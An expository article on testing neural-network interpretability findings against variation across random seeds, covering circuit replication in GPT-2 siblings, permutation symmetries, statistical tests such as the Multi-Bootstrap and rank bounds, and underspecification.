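# Checking Explanations of Neural Networks Against Variation Across Random Seeds

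## Random seeds, retraining and null models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by examining the inner parts of one network. The training program sets that network's initial weights at random and shuffles the training data. A number called the random seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same program with another seed produces a second network, which tends to score about as well as the first on standard tests but has different weights throughout. How much of an explanation of the first network also applies to the second is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about when they need to check.

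A well-known study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), explains how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The study assigns roles in the task to 26 of these 144 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others reduce later heads' attention to it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

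The work described so far concerned one set of weights. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in five more models, which a Stanford project had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Their test uses pairs of prompts that repeat different names and so call for different answers. They run the model on one prompt, replace the outputs of a few heads at the final position with those heads' outputs on the other prompt, and check whether the model switches to the other answer. Then they look for the smallest set of heads whose replacement flips the answer more than 90% of the time. In the table, "8.4" means head 4 of layer 8, counting from zero.

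| Model | Task accuracy | Smallest sufficient set | How often it flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 99.6% | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 10.10, 8.4 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 10.7, 8.0 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 10.5, 8.7 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 10.0, 8.6 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 9.0, 8.7 | 95.6% |

OpenAI's model needs three heads and the five siblings need two, but OpenAI's model comes from a different recipe, so this difference is not evidence about seeds. The fair comparison is among the siblings. In each sibling, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads is enough, and no two siblings have the same pair. At a 95% threshold, three siblings still need two heads and the other two need three. It is not obvious whether these results are one finding repeated five times or five different findings.

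### What a seed fixes

A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from raw text, the seed mainly determines the starting weights and the make-up of each batch of data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra copies of each of five small models in the open Pythia family, varying both. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed creates sequences that no other run contains, as well as changing the order. Researchers can also vary the starting weights and the data order separately. Of the nine Pythia runs in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), three have a new overall seed, three have only a new data order and three have only new starting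 weights.

The seed usually controls less in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The seed still sets the data order and, in the common method LoRA, the starting values of the small extra matrices being trained. Two studies can therefore both report "variation across seeds" but include quite different amounts of randomness.

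Setting a seed does not control all randomness. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point to the low-level software that runs on graphics chips, which may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Users can switch this off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but they cannot control it with a seed. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness and found that every source produced about the same spread. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, and two models from the same set disagreed on more than 10% of test images. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced roughly as much variation as all the other sources together.

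Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found the same sensitivity in language models that they trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. They kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the program split each batch into pieces, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such splits, the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated one set-up exactly, all five runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. Changing the seed is therefore a convenient way to get another network from the same training recipe, but the variation comes from the instability of training, and any small disturbance will produce it.

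### The tools, briefly

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads carry information between positions. The layers between them contain hidden units, or neurons, which work on one position at a time. The network's activations are the values of all these parts for a given input.

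A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some task, like the 26 heads above. To test whether a component of a proposed circuit matters, researchers change its output and check whether the model's answer changes. They either knock the component out, often by replacing its output with an average over other prompts, or swap in its output from a different prompt, as He and colleagues did.

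Two further tools require training a new model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information, though the network may never use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied one with 32,768 directions to the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoder uses at most 50 of them at a time. Researchers call each direction a feature and often label it after looking at the texts that activate it.

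### Three kinds of rerun

"Robust across seeds" can refer to three different experiments.

One way to check an explanation is to retrain the model with a new model seed, which takes more compute than the other checks. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Most interpretability papers study a single released model, mainly because retraining takes so much compute.

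Another approach is to keep the model fixed and repeat the interpretability method with a new tool seed. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for a circuit three times with different seeds and different example sentences, and the circuits overlapped by at least 80%. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes five searches in each of two protein models and keeps only the components found in at least four. In ESM-3, this kept 149 of the 180 attention heads found in any search, but only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons. These are useful checks on the search procedure, but they don't show whether the results would hold in a retrained model.

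The last option is to redraw the data or the control components. A researcher who claims that certain heads matter will often remove an equal number of random heads for comparison, but the result can depend on which random heads are drawn. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing one random set from Pythia 1B moved the measured score from a baseline of 4% to 36%, which made the control heads appear to matter. Eight further draws averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, a model of the same size, the first draw was typical.

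### Null or replication

A null model describes what one would observe if the claimed effect were absent. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a result such as "the internals moved by 0.06" is large or small. The most familiar source of random variation is sampling error, which depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Retraining adds a separate source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 1,000-item benchmark implied a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The paper compares retraining to measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

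That comparison fits claims of difference: this treatment changed the model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features tend to be active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest links in each model and measured the distance between two models as the share of their combined links that appears in only one of them. The fine-tuned models lay 0.057 to 0.061 from the original. But two fine-tuned models that differed only in seed already lay 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The effect of fine-tuning clears that band, so the claim stands. Had the original model been only 0.035 away, the right report would have been a non-detection, even though 0.035 looks like a perfectly respectable change when one has a single fine-tuned model and nothing to compare it with. (A rival null, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, is the same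 architecture with random weights; it tests whether a method reports findings where no learning took place.)

A claim that something exists, such as a certain circuit in models of a certain kind, can be tested by repeating the training with more seeds and counting the runs in which it appears. No difference has to exceed the variation across seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* concerns a stretch of training during which models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine reruns, though accuracy at its lowest point was 15% in one run and 36% in another. That much variation would undermine a claim that some treatment shifted the depth by a few points, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the dip occurs.

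A handful of seeds gives only weak evidence about how often a result occurs. If a circuit appears in five out of five independent runs, the true rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Five seeds can therefore support little more than the claim that the circuit appears in most runs of the same training recipe. With nine out of nine, the lower bound rises to about 72%.

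### One network or the recipe

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model artifact, which is one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the method of drawing starting weights, and the objective. An experiment on one artifact supports conclusions about that artifact but can't establish whether they also hold for the procedure. Which of these checks a paper needs therefore depends on whether its conclusions are about the artifact or the procedure.

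Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a similar point using terms from psychology, where "idiographic" research describes an individual case and "nomothetic" research looks for general laws. He thinks interpretability researchers are mostly looking for general laws, and the way people cite their results suggests he is right. But plenty of legitimate work is about one network. For example, someone auditing a model before release wants to know what that model does, so the findings don't need to hold for models trained from other seeds that will never be deployed.

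The sample size depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance on 100,000 sentences, which gives a very precise estimate for that model. But for a claim about what the training recipe tends to produce, their sample size is one, however many sentences they test. Similarly, a measured difference of 0.06 between a fine-tuned checkpoint and its original describes those two sets of weights and needs no rerun. The seed band is necessary to show that this kind of fine-tuning changes the internals by more than chance would.

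### Matching parts before comparing them

Suppose a researcher does have two networks from one recipe. The obvious comparison, unit 1 with unit 1 and head 4 with head 4, fails for a reason that has nothing to do with what the networks learned. A network with two hidden units is enough to show it:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x)$$

Unit 1 computes $\max(0, x)$ and is active for positive inputs. Unit 2 computes $\max(0, -x)$ and is active for negative inputs. The network's output is $f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x)$. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders the terms of this sum, so $f$ is the same for every input.

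However, the two versions look like opposites when their units are compared by number. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, unit 1 takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2 in the first version and 2, 1, 0 and 0 in the second, a correlation of −0.82. Averaging the two sets of weights is even worse, because the incoming weights 1 and −1 cancel and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

Hidden units can be reordered without changing the network's function, whatever the network's size. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write out the general case. The function stays the same if the columns of the weight matrix that feeds a hidden layer, the layer's biases, and the rows of the next weight matrix are all reordered in the same way. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) cites work on this symmetry from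 as early as 1990. Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the function, because a layer adds up their outputs. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 possible orderings, all equally likely when the starting weights are random.

Transformers have further symmetries of this kind. Li and Shen show that, after adjusting the normalization layers, one can rotate a transformer's whole internal state and change the weights to compensate, without changing the output. A direction that a probe finds in one network therefore has no fixed meaning in a network trained from a different seed until the two are aligned.

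Comparing heads across seeds therefore starts with matching them. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) describes one method, which correlates the activations of every head in one model with those of every head in the same layer of the other, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Layers don't need matching, because each one uses the output of earlier layers, so reordering them would change the function the model computes.

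So among the five siblings, a head's number within its layer is not evidence of similarity (seeds 81 and 777 both use head 8.7) or of difference (seed 21 uses 8.4 and seed 49 uses 8.0). The layer numbers are informative, and in all five pairs one head is in layer 8 and the other is one or two layers later. But these positions can't show whether the five layer-8 heads do the same job. Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and also considers when the parts emerge in training, where they sit, how they connect to other parts and what their weights look like. A search for the best counterpart always returns one, even between unrelated networks, so a high match score also needs a baseline for comparison.

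## Statistical tests that use reruns as the reference

After a researcher matches parts across networks, each rerun gives a number, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of a circuit's heads that have a counterpart. These numbers vary from run to run, and her ability to detect a difference beyond that variation often depends more on how many networks she trained than on how many test questions she used.

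In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains five models from one recipe, with seeds A to E, and fits one part-of-speech probe to each. She tests all five probes on the same 5,000 words. Then she trains each model a little further on dialogue and repeats the measurement.

| Seed | Original model | After dialogue training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 83% | +2 |
| B | 86% | 87% | +1 |
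| C | 78% | 81% | +3 |
| D | 84% | 85% | +1 |
| E | 81% | 84% | +3 |
| Mean | 82% | 84% | +2 |

### Splitting the variance

The average of 82% for the original models would have come out differently with other model seeds, with other tool seeds for the probes, or with another 5,000 words. Variances from independent sources add up. With $S$ models, $T$ probes per model and $m$ test words, the variance of the average is roughly

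$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tool}}}{S\,T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{m}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that one source would produce alone. The number of words appears only in the last term, so a larger test set leaves the other two unchanged.

The five original accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, or a variance of 9.5 squared points. Each model has only one probe, so this variance combines differences between models with variation from the tool. Dividing it by five models gives 1.9. The choice of test words adds at most 0.3, because a right-or-wrong answer with an 82% success rate has a variance of 1,476 squared points, which is divided by 5,000 words. The total is 2.2, so the standard error is $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5 points. Testing on 50,000 words would lower it only to 1.4, while training 20 models and keeping the original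 words would lower it to 0.9.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a way to split the variance between runs into a part from seeds and a part from test items, and apply it to public collections of retrained models. For 1,000 small image classifiers tested on 10,000 images, the item part was only 14% of the variance. The seed part differs greatly from task to task. Among 25 retrained BERT models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. A seed band measured for one score therefore can't be used for another.

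They found that on SST-2, a sentiment test with 872 sentences, the textbook formula for item noise gives a variance 3.6 times as large as the entire observed variance between runs. This happens because all 25 models answered the same sentences, and all got the same 82% of them right. If the sentences had happened to be harder, every score would have dropped together, leaving the differences between models almost unchanged. For a comparison on a fixed benchmark, the observed variance between runs is therefore already the right measure of noise. Adding the item noise again would mean using 20 runs per method when five are enough. However, the conclusion then applies only to that benchmark, not to sentiment sentences in general.

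The explanation tool can also account for much of the variation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automated scores for sparse-autoencoder features, where one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict where the feature is active. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. For one score on a small Pythia model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance, while the choice of autoencoder architecture, which the score is supposed to measure, accounted for less than 7%.

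In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a simpler method, running each benchmark five times on one fixed autoencoder. If repeated scores have standard deviation $s$, the difference between two single scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, a difference has to exceed about $3.93s$ to be reliable at the 95% level. For automated labelling, this threshold was 0.016 on a score of 0.84, which is small enough to be usable. For one benchmark that removes 50 features at a time, it was 0.083, nearly as large as the score of 0.094. Both studies kept the underlying language model fixed.

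How much reruns vary also depends on which stages of training they repeat. Knopov and Shvai split the variance of 125 fine-tuned BERT models and found that the fine-tuning seed contributed more than the pretraining seed on all three tasks. But Sellam and colleagues found that most of the variation in a gender-bias score came from pretraining. Rerunning only fine-tuning takes less compute, but someone who does so can't know in advance which stage contributes more variation.

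### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure that accounts for seeds and test examples together. A bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing from the existing data with replacement, so some items come up more than once and others not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap takes a table of predictions with one row per test example and one column per seed. For the original models in the invented example, the procedure runs as follows.

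1. Compute the accuracy $\hat L(S_j)$ of each model on the full test set and average over the $n_s$ seeds. This gives the estimate $\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_j \hat L(S_j)$, here 82%.
2. Draw five seeds with replacement, for example B, B, D, A and C.
3. Separately, draw 5,000 words with replacement. All the drawn models use the same drawn words.
4. Recompute the accuracies on those words and average them. If the new words happened to leave each accuracy unchanged, this draw would give 83%.
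5. Repeat many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 draws). The spread of the results around 82% estimates the uncertainty of $\hat\theta$, and the middle 95% of them forms a confidence interval.

If the researcher had fitted several probes to each model, she would average over them within each draw rather than count them as extra seeds.

The separate draws are necessary because the 25,000 answers in the table are not independent. A poor model gets thousands of words wrong, and most of the models get a hard word wrong. Sellam and colleagues prove that, with enough seeds and examples, the procedure reproduces the true distribution of the error, whose variance is the sum of a seed term and an example term. Leaving out either kind of draw makes results look more certain than they are. In one comparison from their gender-bias study, the p-value was 0.132 with the full procedure, 0.053 with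 only the examples redrawn, and 0.005 with only the seeds redrawn.

The procedure covers three designs, which differ in what the models are compared with.

**A fixed baseline.** Suppose a published probe on another model reached 78.5% and nobody has rerun it. The researcher computes the interval for her own recipe and reports where 78.5% falls relative to it. She treats the baseline as exact because a single result doesn't show how much reruns would vary.

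Each dialogue-trained model is paired with the original model it started from, which has the same seed. Every draw therefore uses the same seeds and words for both versions, and the researcher looks at the distribution of the difference between them.

If she had trained five new models on dialogue from scratch, they would not be paired with the old models. The procedure would then draw seeds independently for each group but still use the same words for both.

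Pairing makes the estimated gain much more precise because it removes the variation that both versions of a model share. The five paired differences have a standard deviation of only 1 point, so a simple t-interval that treats each seed as one observation gives an average gain of 2.0 points, give or take 1.2. If the same ten accuracies came from ten unrelated models, the gain would be 2.0 points, give or take 4.0, and could easily be zero.

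Giving two runs the same seed number doesn't guarantee that they share anything. Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect seeds to affect two different models in opposite ways. But when Knopov and Shvai compared image classifiers that differed in optimizer or activation function, scores from matching seeds had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. With ten pairs, these correlations are compatible with zero, but they don't suggest that matching seeds helped. Pairing is useful when the treated model is derived from the untreated one.

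### Small numbers of seeds

The Multi-Bootstrap's p-value is the share of draws in which the estimated gain is negative. In the invented example, all five differences are positive, so redrawing the seeds can't produce a negative average. Only the redrawn words could do that, and with a very large test set the p-value would be zero, which implies more confidence than five models can justify.

An exact test avoids the problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats training seeds as the units of replication and uses a sign-flip test. If a treatment has no effect, each seed's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Five differences allow $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs. Only two, all plus and all minus, give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. Getting below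 0.05 takes at least six seeds. The paper also warns against treating its 200 test questions as 200 independent training seeds, an easy mistake when software bases its p-value on the number of questions.

Bootstrap intervals have a related weakness. Redrawing $n$ seeds shrinks the estimated seed variance to $(n-1)/n$ of its proper value, which is 4/5 for five seeds and 1/2 for two. In the example, the published baseline of 78.5% falls outside the Multi-Bootstrap interval for the original models (roughly 79.4% to 84.6%) but inside the t-interval (78.2% to 85.8%), which corrects for the small sample.

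Knopov and Shvai measured the size of this error by simulation. When seeds were the dominant source of variation, nominal 95% intervals from a two-level bootstrap contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the test items contained it about 53% of the time, and training more models did not improve this. For two or three runs, they recommend t-intervals based on the run averages. These will usually be very wide, because a standard deviation computed from two runs depends only on the difference between them.

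### The rank bound

Often there is only one untreated model. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared the original Qwen3-1.7B with the seed band of its fine-tuned versions. They prove a limit on what one can conclude from such a comparison with $k$ reruns.

Their null model is that the untreated model behaves like one more rerun. Formally, the $k+1$ models are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any outcome. Write $D_{ij}$ for the distance between models $i$ and $j$, with 0 for the untreated model. For two or more reruns,

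$$P\Big(D_{01} > \max_{1\le i<j\le k} D_{ij}\Big) \le \frac{1}{k}, \qquad P\Big(\min_{1\le i\le k} D_{0i} > \max_{1\le i<j\le k} D_{ij}\Big) \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The left-hand bound applies when the researcher checks one distance from the untreated model, and the right-hand bound applies when all $k$ distances lie outside the band.

To prove the right-hand bound, call a model the odd one out if all its distances to the others exceed every distance that doesn't involve it. Two models, $a$ and $c$, can't both be the odd one out, because for any third model $g$, the distance from $a$ to $g$ would have to be both larger and smaller than the distance from $c$ to $g$. So at most one of the $k+1$ models is the odd one out, and under exchangeability each has the same chance, which is at most $1/(k+1)$. For a single distance, there are $k(k+1)$ ways to choose an odd model and a partner, and the proof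 shows that the condition can hold for at most $k+1$ of them at once.

With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/5. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all 20 lay outside, which gives a p-value of 1/21.

The size of the effect does not change the bound. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning moved the model 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but with four reruns the p-value still could not fall below 1/5. Turning that gap into a tiny p-value requires an assumption about how often training produces extreme runs, and four runs are too few to check it. Accuracy among the 1,000 image classifiers was far from bell-shaped. Most runs were close together, but the worst fell 8 points below the median. A sample of ten runs includes none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of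 the time. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the 17.8 as a description and base their claim on the size of the effect and its replication in another model.

The distances between pairs of runs are not independent, because each run takes part in several of them, so counting pairs understates the probability of a chance result. Four reruns have six distances between them. If the new distance is larger than all six, counting pairs gives a probability of 1/7, and with 19 reruns it would give 1/172. Suppose that exactly one of the five models is unusual, and that chance decides which. One time in five it is the untreated model, and then all four of its distances exceed all six others. The true probability is 1/5, whatever the number of pairs. The same dependence affects confidence intervals. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which assigns scores to pairs of models, intervals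 from resampling whole models were two to three times wider than intervals from resampling pairs.

Comparing two fine-tuning recipes takes fewer runs. Suppose four models are trained with each recipe, and every model from one recipe ends up further from the starting point than every model from the other. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and two of those splits separate the groups completely. If all eight runs are exchangeable, the probability of complete separation is 2/70, or 1/35. This result is evidence that the two recipes differ in how far they move the model, but it leaves open the original question of whether either recipe moves the model further than its own noise.

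### Exchangeability as an assumption

Every fine-tuned model started from the untreated model, so the untreated model isn't literally another rerun. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe exchangeability as a modelling choice.

The rank bound can be too cautious. Suppose fine-tuning only adds noise, moving the model a distance $r$ in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so two reruns end up about $1.41r$ apart. The untreated model is only $r$ from each rerun, so it would almost never fall outside the band by chance. Other measures of distance may behave differently, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the bound is cautious for theirs.

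The same picture shows why a result inside the band does not rule out a treatment effect. Suppose each run moves 3 units at random, and all runs also move 2 units in one shared direction. The untreated model is then $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$ units from each rerun, while the reruns are about 4.2 units apart. The comparison therefore detects no effect, even though the treatment has changed every model in the same way. With these distances, the untreated model leaves the band only if the shared change is larger than the random one. Chen and colleagues found that a light reinforcement-learning treatment improved the model at its task, yet the treatment's internal effect stayed inside the band.

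Showing that a difference is negligible takes another kind of test. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. She concludes that two recipes are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per recipe. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success when the recipes are truly equal, it is approximately

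$$n \ge 17\,\frac{\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. If the invented probe study used unrelated models with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, a margin of 2 points would take about 41 models per group, and a margin of 1 point about 160. With paired models, whose differences vary by only 1 point, about 11 pairs would be enough for the 1-point margin.

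The paper's motivating case had two runs for each of two training methods. The scores differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval extended well beyond that margin, from −0.032 to +0.043. By the paper's estimate, even identical methods would have passed the test only about 3% of the time, and a fair test would have needed about 12 runs per method.

### Findings that either recur or don't

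Claims of existence need different arithmetic. The 55% lower bound for a finding that appears in five out of five runs is one case of a general formula. For $n$ out of $n$ independent runs, the 95% lower bound on the recurrence rate is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a circuit appears in every run, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the proportion of runs that contain it is about 0.74 for ten seeds and 0.89 for 25. To support the claim that a circuit appears in at least 95% of runs, a researcher needs at least 59 runs, all containing it. A single exception in a small sample lowers the bound sharply, to only 0.34 for four successes out of five.

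By the same formula, if none of five runs shows a particular failure, up to 45% of runs could still have it. Averages over a few runs can also make two recipes seem equivalent when one occasionally fails badly, because the failure may not occur in those runs.

The calculation assumes that the researcher fixed her criterion for "the same finding" before looking at the reruns. If she loosens it whenever a rerun fails to match, she can raise the recurrence rate as high as she likes.

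### How many seeds a claim needs

The table below lists the limits for different numbers of runs. The recurrence columns give 95% lower bounds, and the other columns give the smallest p-value each comparison can produce.

| Runs | Recurrence, all runs agree | Recurrence, one exception | One untreated model against its reruns | Two groups of this size, disjoint ranges | Paired seeds, sign-flip test |
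|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 0.09 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 19 | 85% | 77% | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 89% | 82% | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The comparison with a single untreated model is the most demanding because more fine-tuning runs improve the estimate of the noise but still share one starting point. A researcher with six pretrained models from different seeds could fine-tune each of them once and reach a p-value of 0.03 with the sign-flip test. She would also learn whether the effect holds for the pretraining recipe, which reruns from one released model can't establish.

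These are best cases, in which every run points the same way. To plan for a realistic effect, a researcher needs to estimate the variation between runs, usually from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach on the 1,000 image classifiers. They estimated the spread from five runs per group, computed the number of runs needed for an equivalence test, and then drew that many new runs. They planned for an 80% chance of success, but the actual rate was 60% to 66%, because small pilots tend to miss the rare bad seeds and so underestimate the spread. Using a deliberately high estimate of the variance raised the success rate to 78% to 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

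## Underspecification: models that score alike and behave differently

Networks that differ only in their random seed usually get similar test scores when the test questions come from the same source as the training data, but they can behave very differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) named this problem and looked for it in image recognition, language processing and medicine.

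### What the training data leaves open

Call a trained model's input-output function $f$ a predictor. Its risk is its average loss on examples from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same risk. Testing on held-out data drawn from $P$ can't distinguish these predictors, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one the developer gets. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't produce a new predictor.

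The simplest example in the paper is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people $I$ grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \Big(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\Big) I$$

Early case counts therefore determine $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the ten-day infection peaks with about 30% of the population ill at once, and the two-day infection with less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting guess for $D$.

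Misleading data can cause a different kind of failure, called structural. One skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicts the label in those photographs, so the best predictor on the training distribution has to use it, and every rerun probably will too. New seeds won't expose this kind of failure, so a narrow seed band is evidence only that the recipe is consistent, not that the networks have learned the right thing.

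### Retraining followed by stress tests

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the seed. They check that the runs score almost equally on held-out data, then compare them on stress tests, whose inputs are chosen to reveal what a model relies on. They look for a large spread between the runs' stress-test scores that the standard score doesn't predict. A lower average isn't enough, since a structural failure would lower every run's score.

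For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier, 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint. The stress tests included heavily damaged versions of ImageNet photographs, with the damage added artificially, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

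| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones, but only about three times as much on images with altered brightness. A training recipe can therefore be strongly underspecified for one behaviour and hardly at all for another. Accuracy on undamaged images had little correlation with accuracy on damaged ones, so one could not use it to pick out the robust runs in advance.

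Accuracy on ObjectNet varies little between runs in the table, yet two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the models are wrong on three out of four ObjectNet images and there are many ways to be wrong.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. One task was to rate the similarity of two sentences. To measure gender stereotyping, they took sentences about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", and had the models rate how similar each was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. They correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged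 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all 100 scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the stereotype correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of model, so changing the seed covered most of a range that a reader might have attributed to differences in design. Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 on the two tasks, which suggests that developers could discourage the stereotype without losing much accuracy.

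Some of the spread between runs comes from luck with particular test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The paper estimates that these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08 with an unlimited test set. Almost all the variance among the BERT-base runs was therefore luck, while the BERT-large runs differed in quality.

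D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the variation by calculating how much accuracy would vary if errors fell at random among the runs. The ResNet-50 runs varied more than that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), but not clearly so on ImageNet (p = 0.20). A similar check weakens one of the medical examples. Ten retrained classifiers of skin conditions seemed to vary especially on two skin types, but noise could explain one of these results (p = 0.29), and the other (p = 0.03) is less convincing because it was one of four such tests.

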